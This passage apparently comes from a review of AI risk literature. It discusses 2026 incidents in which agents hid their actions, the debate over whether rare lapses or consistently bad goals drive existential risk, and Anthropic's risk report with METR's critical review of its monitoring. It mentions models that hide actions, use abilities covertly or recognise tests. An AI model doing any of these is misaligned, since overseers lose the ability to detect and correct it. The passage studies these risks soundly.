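Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful. The incidents of 2026 came to light while the agents were still bad at hiding what they had done and far from able to do serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely, which is how Wentworth's loop should work. Shah and colleagues similarly rely on the assumption that AI abilities will not jump suddenly as developers put more into training, so each generation gives some warning about the next. Neither argument helps if the first agent that can hide its actions well is also the first that can do great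 damage.

How visible a problem is also depends on how often it occurs. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asks whether the main danger is an AI that consistently pursues some large unintended goal or one that does so only very rarely. RohanS is about 90% confident that today's systems do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but believes the rare exceptions could still carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed and expected most of the risk to come from AIs that consistently pursue bad goals.

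A rare lapse would be an accident even under the argument that opened this section, because it departs from how the system normally works. It would also be hard to find in advance. If a model lapses once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a model doing a billion tasks a day would lapse about a thousand times a day. People could learn from those lapses as long as all of them were minor.

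### METR's judgement of the present risk

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. In its own *Risk Report* (2026), the company supports this estimate by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

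METR reviewed this case in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

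In the example of the three safeguards, this means that a way through may well exist but the agent probably can't find it yet. A valve that sticks once in 10,000 operations will not stick more often next year, so an engineer can keep using that figure. But an estimate that depends on what a model cannot do has to be redone for each new model.
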